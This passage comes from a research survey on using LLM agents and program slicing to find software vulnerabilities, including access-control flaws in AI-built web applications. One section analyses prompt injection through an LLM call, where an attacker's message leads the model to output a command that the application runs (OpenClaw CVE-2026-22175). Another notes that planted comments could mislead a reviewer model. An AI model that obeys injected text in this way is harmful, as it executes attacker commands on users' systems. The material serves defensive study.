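The agent asked for a slice only after it had found the flaw through narrower questions about one variable or one check. In a second case, Sonnet patched a known integer overflow in libxml2 and again requested a slice last, after listing the function's memory copies and tracing the lengths they used. The slice showed the size calculation next to the memory allocation, which made the overflow visible.

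The libtiff result is less impressive as a discovery because the agent had the file, the type of flaw and a version of the code that contained it, and the maintainers had fixed the flaw in June 2025. The calling program, not the image file, sets these offsets, so an attacker would need a program that takes them from untrusted input.

In a third case, the agent audited GGML, a machine-learning library with 8,667 functions. It located 54 places that allocate memory and more than 300 dangerous operations, then read the code around the suspicious ones. It reported three main problems and 12 smaller ones. One of the main problems was a multiplication that could overflow before an allocation. Lekssays does not describe running GGML to confirm the problems.

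Lekssays estimates that reading all of GGML would take hundreds of millions of tokens, but its 246,000 lines come to about 2.5 million at ten tokens a line. Selective reading would still save many tokens, though he gives no token counts for any of the three cases, so the size of the saving is unknown. He also didn't run the agent without the graph tools, so his cases show that a model can use a slicer but don't show whether it needs one.

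### DREA separates planning from searching

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) measured what an agent gains by fetching code. The system uses plain text search instead of a code graph, and it has two models. The planner, a strong model, reads one function, flags a possible vulnerability and requests evidence, such as the function's callers or the code that checks permissions. The explorer, a small model on a local server, can list directories, find files by name, search text and read files. It returns a structured summary, and the planner either requests more evidence or returns a verdict. A typical review takes about ten rounds.

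One of their examples is CVE-2021-43781, in a Python library that manages draft records:

```
publish(id, user):
    require_permission(user, "publish")
    draft = find the draft with this id
    publish the draft
```

The function has a permission check but doesn't pass it the draft that the user wants to publish. DREA's explorer found that similar functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts pass the draft to the check, and that the default policy lets any user publish. A user can therefore publish someone else's draft. The repair finds the draft first and passes it to the check.

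A backward slice from the last line could include the permission check and perhaps the policy. It would leave out the similar functions, because `publish` doesn't depend on them. An agent can compare functions that do similar jobs even when no dependence connects them.

Sun and Meng tested DREA on 100 Python flaws and their repaired versions. Each planner also judged the same functions without any other code:

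| Planner | Flawed versions flagged, function only → DREA | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39 → 80 | 32 → 45 | 19 → 42 |
| GLM-4.7 | 54 → 59 | 43 → 38 | 26 → 34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 → 53 | 25 → 28 | 21 → 30 |

Random guessing would get about 25 pairs right, so the planners did no better than chance when they read only the function. DeepSeek's gain with DREA is large. The other two planners gained eight and nine pairs, which could be partly luck.

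For DeepSeek, the researchers also tried the whole file, and a single agent that did its own searching:

| What DeepSeek-V3.2 worked with | Flawed versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs with both right | Paid tokens per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function | 39 | 32 | 19 | 3,000 |
| The whole file | 57 | 41 | 26 | 20,000 |
| Search tools, one agent | 73 | 64 | 24 | 442,000 |
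| DREA | 80 | 45 | 42 | 88,000 |

Giving DeepSeek search tools alone worked no better than giving it the whole file. It flagged more flawed functions, but also many more repaired ones. Sun and Meng think that raw code building up in the single agent's context overloaded it, whereas DREA's planner read only the explorer's summaries. That is plausible, but DREA's explorer also processed about 1.3 million tokens per function, three times the single agent's total, so some of the gain may come from more searching or from having a second model. The test never gave DeepSeek a slice, so it supports DREA only over a whole file, which is a weaker baseline than a well-chosen slice.

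Sun and Meng calculate that using a local explorer cuts the cost of paid tokens by a factor of 16 to 48, depending on the planner. The calculation assumes that a single paid model would process as many tokens as DREA's two models do together. The single agent they actually ran used five times as many paid tokens as DREA. Neither figure includes the cost of running the explorer's server.

With DeepSeek, DREA used an average of 1.7 million tokens on the flaws it missed, compared with 1.2 million on those it caught. Long searches probably meant that the planner was stuck.

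### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A reviewer who has to fix a flaw needs a correct explanation as well as a correct label. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each explanation of a correctly flagged flaw with the flaw's public description and its repair. Two security researchers checked 50 of these judgements; one agreed with 48 and the other with 47.

With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 flaws and explained 36 of them correctly, compared with 39 flagged and 23 explained correctly when it read only the function. DREA therefore added 41 correct labels but only 13 correct explanations. Correct explanations rose from 31 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 29 to 32 for GLM-4.7. An explanation counted as wrong if it described a different flaw, even a plausible one.

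When the planners got the reason wrong, they often blamed poor input validation, whatever the actual flaw. DREA did best on flaws where untrusted data flows to a dangerous operation. With DeepSeek, it judged both versions correctly in 9 of 13 pairs involving cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. For improper access control, no planner got more than 20% of the pairs right, although Sun and Meng used a permission flaw to illustrate how DREA works. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that fetching the relevant code is not enough to judge access-control flaws correctly.

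### Slices that grow on request

PoVGen and AutoTrace still use a slicer, but let a model decide where to extend the slice. Both start from a known flaw.

Nong and Cai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models*, built PoVGen to create inputs that trigger known flaws in C and C++ programs. It first has to find the line where the flaw takes effect, which may be far from the fix. In the communications library PJSIP, one fix is at line 2360 of a file, while the invalid read happens at line 1760, in another function. PoVGen finds such lines in four steps:

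1. A slicer works backward and forward from the lines that the fix changed.
2. GLM-5.2, an open model, reads the slice and names other functions whose code it needs.
3. The slicer adds the parts of those functions that dependences connect to the slice. PoVGen repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to three rounds.
4. A small trained model reads the result and picks the line.

Later stages search for a path to that line and for an input that makes the program follow it.

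When PoVGen has no fix to start from, it slices from the program's entry points. On 490 past flaws, its recall for the right lines was 79% when it started from the fix and 63% when it started from the entry points. This is fairly direct evidence of how much the starting point matters, although the fix may also have helped the small model interpret the slice. PoVGen triggered 79% of the flaws with the fix and 65% without it, and running the programs confirmed each success. Nong and Cai didn't compare the growing slices with slices of a fixed depth, so the value of letting a model request functions remains unknown. The requests cost about four cents per flaw.

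*AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) looks for the statement where a repaired flaw caused harm, slicing one function at a time instead of building a long slice. In the font library FreeType, the fix for CVE-2014-9659 adds a check to one function, but the out-of-bounds read happens in another file. AutoTrace slices the function with the fix, finds nothing dangerous, and follows the unchecked value into a second function and then a third, which uses the value to read from an array.

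At each step, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash can stay in the function, enter a callee, return to a caller, or trace where a returned value came from. AutoTrace ranks the functions it might visit next by a score:

score = 100 × p − 10 × d

Here p is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the function is worth reading, and d is the function's distance in calls from the fix. A function two calls away with a p of 0.9 scores 70, so it comes before a function one call away with a p of 0.75, which scores 65.

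A statement that the model proposes is accepted only if Joern finds a path of dependences to it from a value that the fix protects, and the calls along that path connect. A second agent can reject a proposal that passes these tests but can't accept one that fails. Memory leaks are the exception, because the flaw is a missing release and leaves no path to find. Misleading comments planted by an attacker might still steer the model away from a flaw, but they can't create the path that a false report would need.

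Zibaeirad and colleagues tested AutoTrace on 744 flaws in C and C++ code. The first column counts the functions from the fix to the unsafe statement, including both ends:

| Functions | Flaws | Exact statement found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fix and flaw in the same function) | 564 | 78% |
| 2 | 98 | 72% |
| 3 | 53 | 57% |
| 4 or more | 29 | 59% |

AutoTrace found the statement for 75% of all the flaws and for 118 of the 180 (66%) that crossed functions. VulTrigger, an earlier tool that classifies slices by fixed rules, found it for 70% of all the flaws. The set of flaws came from VulTrigger's developers. When Nong and Cai ran VulTrigger on other flaws, its recall was only 31%, so AutoTrace's 75% may not hold elsewhere either.

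AutoTrace and a language model given code retrieved by search both covered 593 of the same flaws. AutoTrace found the exact statement for 71% of them, and the search-based system did so for 38%. The two systems used different models, so the graph may not explain the whole gap.

Many of AutoTrace's failures came from the graph rather than the model. In *AutoTrace and Evidence-Gated Trigger Localization*, Vaughan reports that 141 of the 744 runs timed out or failed, mostly because Joern reached a three-hour limit. If all 141 count as misses, they make up three-quarters of the 186 flaws AutoTrace missed. Vaughan reports a median run time of 42 minutes, and one run in ten took about 14 hours or more.

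The researchers then turned AutoTrace's results into 771 pairs of slices, one from before each fix and one from after. The slices run from the source to the unsafe statement and have a median length of about 90 lines. The two versions in a pair typically differ in three lines, and even the strongest models they tested had trouble telling them apart. The slices started in the right place and contained the code that separates safe from unsafe, so the remaining errors were failures to recognise the flaw.

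### Can models compute slices themselves?

A model that could slice code accurately would make a separate slicer unnecessary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SLICEFORMER*, gave GPT-5 short programs and asked for the backward slice on one variable. With step-by-step prompting, its slice matched the reference exactly for 14% of the Java programs, which averaged 19 lines, and 13% of the Python ones. NS-Slicer, a trained slicer built on a 125-million-parameter model, matched 82% of the Java slices, and the researchers' own SliceFormer matched 92%.

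An exact match is a strict test, but GPT-5 also identified only 60% of the dependences in the Java programs, compared with 96% for NS-Slicer. Language models in the study tended to include unrelated lines or leave out necessary ones, and some rewrote code they should have copied.

The comparison puts GPT-5 at a disadvantage because the reference slices came from JavaSlicer, a conventional tool, and the small models had trained on tens of thousands of its slices. *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead used reference slices that people marked by hand. On 1,000 short Java programs, JavaSlicer's output exactly matched the hand-marked slices 30% of the time, and NS-Slicer's did so 1% of the time. The small models had learned to imitate JavaSlicer, even where people would mark the slices differently.

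Chang and colleagues' SliceMate divides slicing among three GPT-4o agents. The first slices the function that contains the criterion, fetches the functions that the slice calls, and slices again until no new calls appear. The second removes irrelevant lines and lists missing ones, and the third repairs the slice. The checks and repairs continue for up to five rounds.

| Programs | Exact slices | Needed statements included | Included statements that belong |
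|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Short Java | 54% | 94% | 95% |
| Large Python | 2% | 69% | 93% |
| Large Java | 6% | 68% | 90% |

Without the checks by the second and third agents, exact matches on short programs fell from 69% to 25% in Python and from 54% to below 1% in Java.

On the large programs, which averaged 2,106 statements, SliceMate left out almost a third of the statements that belonged in the slice. A security reviewer could lose the one check that makes the code safe and have no sign that it was missing. Joern did much worse on the same programs, including only 19% of the needed statements in Python and 23% in Java. Its score may be low partly because the annotators counted items such as import statements, which a dependence graph can omit. Even so, systems that treat Joern's slices as complete may miss code they need, and most of the tools in the earlier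 cases use Joern.

Better slices did help a model find bugs. Chang and colleagues gave LLM4FPM slices from several slicers and asked it to locate ordinary bugs in Java projects. With SliceMate's slices, its first ten suggestions included a faulty element for 75% of the bugs, 21 percentage points more than with the next best slicer. A SliceMate slice of a large program costs about $0.15, so slicing from 10,000 starting points would cost about $1,500, not including the review itself.

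### Bug-finding agents without a slicer

Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used general-purpose Claude and GPT models to look for unknown flaws in many kinds of software. Their agents study the target, choose which parts and types of flaw to pursue, propose specific flaws, and test each proposal. None of the methods they describe involves computing program slices:

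| Target | How the code was chosen | How proposals were tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Agents linked related functions and aimed a fuzzer at them | Running the kernel | About 200 distinct crashes, with more than 20 CVE numbers so far |
| XNU, Apple's kernel | One module and one type of flaw per prompt | Running a kernel that detects memory errors | Several flaws, some already fixed |
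| Windows drivers | All functions reachable from a chosen point, such as an input handler | Symbolic execution | Multiple flaws in drivers from Microsoft and others |
| Web applications | Agents explored the code | Running attacks on a local copy | More than 200 reports on about 25 applications, including several critical flaws |

A fuzzer runs a program on many automatically varied inputs, and symbolic execution determines which inputs could make a program follow a given path. The method for Windows drivers comes closest to slicing because it follows calls from a starting point, but it keeps whole functions and ignores the dependences inside them.

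One of the Linux flaws, like the logoff flaw in ksmbd, depends on two threads, so a slicer that follows only one would miss it. A thread that sends a packet through several network devices makes a copy for each device except the last, which gets the original. If another thread adds a device at the wrong moment, the kernel treats two devices in turn as the last and uses the original packet after freeing it. The agent grouped functions that send packets with functions that add devices and focused the fuzzer on them, and the fuzzer then triggered the crash.

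The XNU flaw they describe in most detail took almost no context to recognize. According to a comment, the code should reuse a buffer if it is large enough, but the comparison below the comment is reversed. The mistake shipped in September 2023 and stayed until March 2026. Any reviewer that read those few lines closely could have caught it, so the difficulty was getting to them. Anthropic's account of the shared-folder flaw in ksmbd likewise describes Claude finding it by reading the code.

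Agents also found flaws in code that other agents had written. In a project run by Bajaj and colleagues, agents have rewritten 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The rewriting agents had received descriptions of earlier flaws and instructions to avoid them. A single review by another agent with a similar list of flaws still found several reintroduced flaws per library on average.

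These results don't give detection rates, because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. False alarms were common. Most of the proposals about Windows drivers were wrong, and many reports about web applications were false even though the agents had run their own attacks. In some cases the attack worked only in the test environment.

### A guide or a saving

Several results suggest that agents need help choosing what to read. DREA's single agent flagged 64 of 100 repaired functions after filling its context with raw code, and o3 found Heelan's flaw less often in the larger input. In firmware, Bajaj and colleagues found that agents without tools for analysing compiled code were less effective because they ran short of context.

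But tools and methods other than slicing can also guide an agent. DREA's explorer used text search, and the kernel agents worked through modules and types of flaw. When Bajaj and colleagues accidentally left an analysis tool switched off, the agent used a basic disassembler, which lists a program's machine instructions, and still found problems in the driver. Strong models can evidently find serious flaws without slices, which supports the view that slicing mainly saves money.

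The tokens saved by slicing can still determine how much code a team can review. DREA processed between 350,000 and 1.6 million tokens per function, depending on the planner. At that rate, a codebase with 10,000 functions would take between 3.5 and 16 billion tokens. LLM4FPM used about 6,800 tokens per warning, or 68 million for 10,000 warnings, though judging a warning is an easier task. A team with a fixed budget might therefore review far more code with slices, even if an agent would do better on each function it reached.

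None of these studies ran the same agent on the same code twice, once with a slicer and once with only text search and file reading. Such a test would need to report results by type of flaw. In FreeType, a slicer can follow the chain of dependences from the missing check to the bad read. In the draft library, the best clue was in functions that `publish` never calls, and a text search for `require_permission` would find them immediately.

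## Missing checks and other flaws that slices leave out in AI-written applications

The flaw in the draft library was a permission check that did not depend on which draft the user wanted to publish. Missing checks and checks of the wrong thing are among the most common flaws in applications that AI agents write from scratch, and slicing is badly suited to finding them.

### Which flaws AI-written applications contain

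Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for applications built with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) or Lovable (a service that builds applications from descriptions). They kept an application only if an AI had made the first commit and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. That left 9,041 applications, nearly all of them web applications. They then randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications live on the internet.

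Two coding agents each audited every application with two sets of security instructions, and together they filed 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and had another agent look for a working attack on each of the 2,125 remaining candidates. Two researchers then reviewed the 1,287 that passed and confirmed 1,186 flaws. 91% of the applications had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Flaws | Share | Applications affected |
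|---|---|---|---|
| Access control (who may do what) | 339 | 29% | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 17% | 54% |
| Authentication (checking who someone is) | 176 | 15% | 52% |
| Cryptography | 112 | 9% | 37% |
| Unsafe settings | 108 | 9% | 37% |
| Supply chain, such as outdated packages | 73 | 6% | 28% |
| Insecure design | 62 | 5% | 25% |
| Other | 117 | 10% | not combined |

Faulty business rules would mostly count as insecure design. Memory errors are the main flaws in FormAI's C programs, but they have no row because most of these applications use JavaScript or TypeScript, which manage memory automatically.

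The security company Tenzai tested five coding agents and found an even sharper split. According to SecurityWeek, none of the applications they built had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, but all five agents wrote code that let an attacker make the server send requests to any address. According to a talk abstract on the AppSec Day Israel site, the agents consistently kept user input separate from database commands but did poorly on complex permission rules, even with detailed guidance. Injection was still common in the applications Deng and colleagues studied, perhaps partly because those applications came from ordinary users, who probably gave less guidance.

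In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 400 web applications from 100 specifications. Scanners reported 6,721 findings, of which 37% concerned unsafe settings and 22% concerned outdated components. But scanners rarely detect missing permission checks, so these results are weak evidence of how common such flaws were.

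Neither study audited comparable applications written by people. Two studies that did compare human and AI code disagree. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions written by people and had older models write each one again from its description. Semgrep then scanned every version:

| Language | Human functions with a security finding | AI functions with a security finding, by model |
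|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

Human-written C code had more high-severity findings, mostly buffer overflows, than any model's C code. But the AI-written functions were only about half as long, so they had fewer places for errors.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, compared code that comments credited to AI with older human code of similar length from the same projects. CodeQL raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code. Both had about 0.5 high-risk alerts per thousand lines. AI code had a higher rate of high-risk alerts than human code in C and a lower rate in Python and Java, the reverse of what Improta and colleagues found. Developers had already selected and edited this AI code, which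 may explain part of the disagreement. The two studies don't support a general claim that AI code is more or less secure than human code, and neither measured missing permission checks well.

Results also depend on whether a study counts files or applications. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of the AI-generated code it scanned on GitHub. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, an application with 20 files would have at least one 92% of the time. The role of AI also varies between projects. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories, AI mostly writes tests, boilerplate and code that connects other components, while people still write most of the core logic and security-critical settings. Missing checks may therefore be less common in those projects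 than in applications that agents write alone.

### An order that anyone can read

Tenzai's results suggest that a current agent would write the order lookup with a safe query:

```
 9      sql = "SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = ?"
10      row = db.execute(sql, [order_id]).fetchone()
```

The placeholder prevents SQL injection, but the application never checks who owns an order. A customer who changes the order number in the page's address from 1041 to 1042 sees someone else's order.

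A backward slice from line 10 still contains the same seven lines. The slice is correct, but it doesn't reveal the missing check, because a check that nobody wrote has no dependences. The same lines would be safe in an internal tool where every user may read every order. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a handler that returns an invoice to any logged-in user, which would be correct if invoices were shared documents.

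The evidence that orders are private may be in another module:

```
invoices.py:
    show_invoice(request):
        invoice = find the invoice with this number
        if invoice.customer is not request.user:
            return "not found"
        show the invoice
```

This function, like the similar ones in the draft library, would be missing from the slice at any call depth. The rule might also appear in the specification, for example as "customers can see only their own orders".

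A slice may omit an ownership check even when the handler has one. Suppose a programmer fixes the order lookup by comparing `row["customer"]` with the current user. The comparison has to come after line 10, which fetches the row, so a backward slice from line 10 contains the same lines before and after the fix, and no reviewer model could tell the versions apart. A slice from line 14, which sends the page to the visitor, would include the comparison because its result determines whether line 14 runs. To find missing ownership checks, a slicer has to start where data leaves the application as well as at the database call.

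A code comment can point to a missing check. In one of Deng and colleagues' applications, the login code found a user by email address and logged them in without checking a password, with a comment about adding the check later. Deng and colleagues attributed 50 flaws (4%) to such temporary or unfinished code. A slice of bare lines would omit the comment, but a slice of whole functions, which worked better for MalTotal, would include it.

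### Flows that a slicer cannot follow

Besides overlooking missing checks, a slicer can miss code that exists, as it did with the two threads in ksmbd.

Sometimes the dangerous operation isn't on the slicer's list of sinks. A travel site might preview links with `webgrab.load(link)`, a call to an outside package that lets an attacker make the server request private addresses. A language model could add `load` to the list, as MalTotal's model did with sensitive functions. Adding sinks wouldn't help with a shop that runs `charge(price * quantity)` and accepts a quantity of −3, which turns the charge into a refund. Charging customers is normal for a shop, and the flaw is a missing check on the quantity.

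Other programs choose which function to call only when they run:

```
name = request.args["report"]
make_report = getattr(reports, name)
make_report(request)
```

This Python code calls whichever function in `reports` the visitor names. A slicer reading the source can include every function in the module, which makes the slice larger, or include none and miss the dangerous one. Web frameworks cause a similar problem because they call handlers themselves. A slicer that looks for a handler's callers may find none, and so miss a login check that the framework runs before the handler.

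Data can also leave the program and come back. One handler might save a new user's display name in a database, and an administrator's page might later print it:

```
sign_up(request):
    save request.name in the users table

admin_page():
    for each row in the users table:
        write row.name into the page     # runs any script in the name
```

A slice from the last line stops at the database read unless the slicer can link that read to `sign_up`, which writes to the same column. The slicer could match reads to writes by table and column name, but this would link many unrelated handlers when they use the same table. Treating everything from the database as untrusted avoids this matching but raises more false alarms. With a queue or a second service, the sending code may be in another repository or language, so the slicer may not have it.

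Finally, the safety of code can depend on a setting outside it. Many small applications let the browser query the database directly, with a line such as `db.from("orders").select()`. The database's access rules determine whether a visitor gets their own orders or everyone's. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, in which weak access rules let attackers without an account read user data from Lovable-generated sites. In their audit, 135 of the 1,186 flaws (11%) were in configuration. If the rules exist only in a hosting company's control panel, neither a slice nor a reading of every file in the repository will reveal them.

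The packages an application installs can also be a source of risk. Andročec added a paragraph of security requirements to half of the prompts. This cut findings per application by about a third, and high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the applications also declared twice as many packages, and high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. In the JavaScript applications, 220 of those warnings came from packages that were absent from the matching application built without the paragraph. All 220 traced to three packages whose build tools had known flaws, and those flaws weren't visible in the generated source. Comparing the package list with a database of known flaws finds such problems without slicing or a reviewer model.

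### Data that passes through a language model

Many new applications call a language model themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had a flaw (CVE-2026-22175) that works roughly like this:

```
prompt = instructions + message        # an attacker can write the message
reply = model(prompt)
if reply asks to run a command:
    spawn(reply.command)               # sink
```

A slicer working backward from `spawn` reaches the call to the model, but the source code doesn't show how the model's reply depends on the message. The model may copy the attacker's command from the message into its reply, summarise the message or ignore it. A tool that treats the reply as independent of the prompt misses the attack, while treating the reply as dependent on everything in the prompt raises many false alarms.

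Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, estimated these missing dependences by watching what models do. Their method, PRISM, works on each value that a program inserts into a prompt:

1. An agent finds the call, fills in plausible values and runs the prompt.
2. Three models compare the inserted value with the output and choose from 25 labels, such as "fragment copy", "paraphrase", "binary decision" and "ignored". PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of them chose.
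3. PRISM treats a value p as unable to reach the output only if all its labels, L(p), belong to the set N = {ignored, missing context, missing capabilities, policy refusal}. In symbols, reach(p) is false when L(p) ⊆ N and true otherwise.
4. For values that can reach the output, another model reads the source and judges whether the output reaches the sink.

The researchers tested this on 353 pairs of an inserted value and a sink in Python programs. Human reviewers had judged that an attacker's text could get through in 110 of them.

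| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume every value gets through | 31% | 100% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 judges the whole flow at once | 69% | 39% | 0.50 |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 for the last step | 73% | 94% | 0.82 |

The labels can't explain most of this gain, because they can only rule flows out and so can't have raised recall from 39% to 94%. That rise probably came from asking GPT-5.5 a narrower question, whether the model's output reaches the sink, but Xu and colleagues did not test that question without the labels. Most of the flows that PRISM still missed went through callbacks, framework code or several processing steps, which are also hard for ordinary slicers.

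The labels did little to shorten slices. In 263 of 295 files, every inserted value could affect the output, so there was nothing to remove. The average reduction was 23% in the 14 files where PRISM removed any lines, but only 1.1% across all files. A slicer can therefore keep everything that goes into a prompt without making slices much longer.

Treating the labels with caution is also safer, because they describe how models handled ordinary values, and an attacker can choose a value that is harder to ignore. The reviewers judged that an attacker's text could still reach the sink in four of the 30 combinations labeled "ignored". For each of six OpenClaw flaws, PRISM correctly classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version. In one repaired version, however, the value was blocked because the model refused the request, and a different model might not.

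### Starting from every entry point

A reviewer can avoid depending on a list of dangerous operations by starting from every route, meaning each combination of address and request type that a web application accepts. ABSENTIA, the system that Duarte and colleagues built, does this with agents:

1. One agent works out which framework, database and login system the application uses, and how it decides who may see which records.
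2. Two more agents write search patterns for the application's routes, permission checks and database queries. ABSENTIA uses the matches to build a map of each route.
3. A separate agent reviews each route. It reads the handler, follows calls into other files, and lists the properties the route should guarantee, such as "only the account that owns an invoice can read it". For each property, it looks for the code that enforces it and tries to describe a request that would break it.
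4. Another agent looks for routes that are dangerous in combination. For example, one route might store an uploaded file under any name, and another might serve stored files without checking them.

The researchers tested it on 30 publicly reported access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. All the agents used MiniMax-2.5, an open model, and a stronger model checked a sample of their reports.

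| Reviewer | Known flaws found, of 30 | Reports per case | Sampled reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | not given | not checked |
| Semgrep | 0 | 213 | not checked |
| One agent, free to explore | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| One agent per route | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| One agent per route, listing properties | 19 | 77 | 51% |

Reviewing route by route accounted for almost all the difference. The free agent could take 200 steps but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the review complete. Listing properties cut the number of reports by a third but may not have made them more accurate, since a human reviewer confirmed 42% of sampled reports with this step and 43% without it.

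ABSENTIA's map included the vulnerable route in 27 of the 30 cases (90%), but the agent reported the flaw in 19 of those 27 (70%). With Claude Sonnet 5 reading the same routes, detection rose to 22 of 27. When Sonnet repeated the mapping, however, it found none of the three missing routes.

The reviews cost about 20 cents a route, or $44 for the median application and $316 for the most expensive. ABSENTIA doesn't use a slicer, so these results support starting from every route but don't show whether a slice from each route would contain enough code. A slice for the order lookup would still have to include the rule about who owns an order.

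### Sibling handlers, specifications and samples

That rule can come from code that does a similar job. Duarte and colleagues mention two earlier tools, RoleCast and MACE, that compare the checks on similar operations. A third, MOCGuard, infers ownership from the database's structure. For example, if the `orders` table has a `customer` column, orders probably belong to customers, even if no handler checks ownership.

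Comparison suits a mistake that Deng and colleagues found in 110 cases (9%), in which an agent had protected some of the code but not all the places that needed it. In one application, the agent added an API-key check to a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers open:

```
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)      # protected
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)        # open
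app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)          # open
```

A tool that treats the most common pattern as correct might flag the new check as the anomaly. It is better to show a model both kinds of handler and ask whether there is a reason for the difference. If the agent left the check out of every handler, comparing them won't reveal that it is missing.

The specification can supply a rule that no handler follows. Given the sentence about customers and their orders, a model reading the order lookup would have reason to look for an ownership check. But in 658 of Deng and colleagues' cases (55%), the user's request did not state the security requirement that the code broke, so the original request would often not help a reviewer. Specifications can also be wrong. In one project, the agent was instructed to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each letter along the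 alphabet, and it did. A reviewer who treated those instructions as the standard would approve the result.

Deng and colleagues also tested how instructions affect a coding agent by having GPT-5.6 Terra repeat 70 tasks that had originally produced flaws. With a short prompt, the flaw came back in 26% of runs. Asking for code "ready for production" lowered this to 11%, but a prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 46%, apparently because the agent followed the details too literally. A reviewer model might also follow a long specification too literally, although the researchers tested only agents writing code. A short list of who may read and change each kind of record would state the missing rules without prescribing how to implement them.

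A team can estimate how much the slicer misses by fully reviewing a random sample of the files it passed over. If the team finds no flaws in n files, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of all the passed-over files contain a flaw that this kind of review would find. For a sample of 60, the limit is 5%, so nearly 100 of 2,000 passed-over files could still be flawed. Deng and colleagues used the same rule to estimate a miss rate below 15% after two outside researchers audited 20 of their repositories and found nothing new. The sample should be random rather than chosen by the slicer's own rules, because a code author who knows those rules could write code to exploit them.

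A sample of single files would still miss the order flaw if the rule appears only in `invoices.py`. The team can review all the code in a small application together. The median application in Deng and colleagues' full collection has 8,254 lines, or about 83,000 tokens, which fits in a current context window. The applications in ABSENTIA's test had a median of 151,000 lines of server code, or about 1.5 million tokens, so a team would have to sample groups of related handlers, such as all those that return a customer's records.
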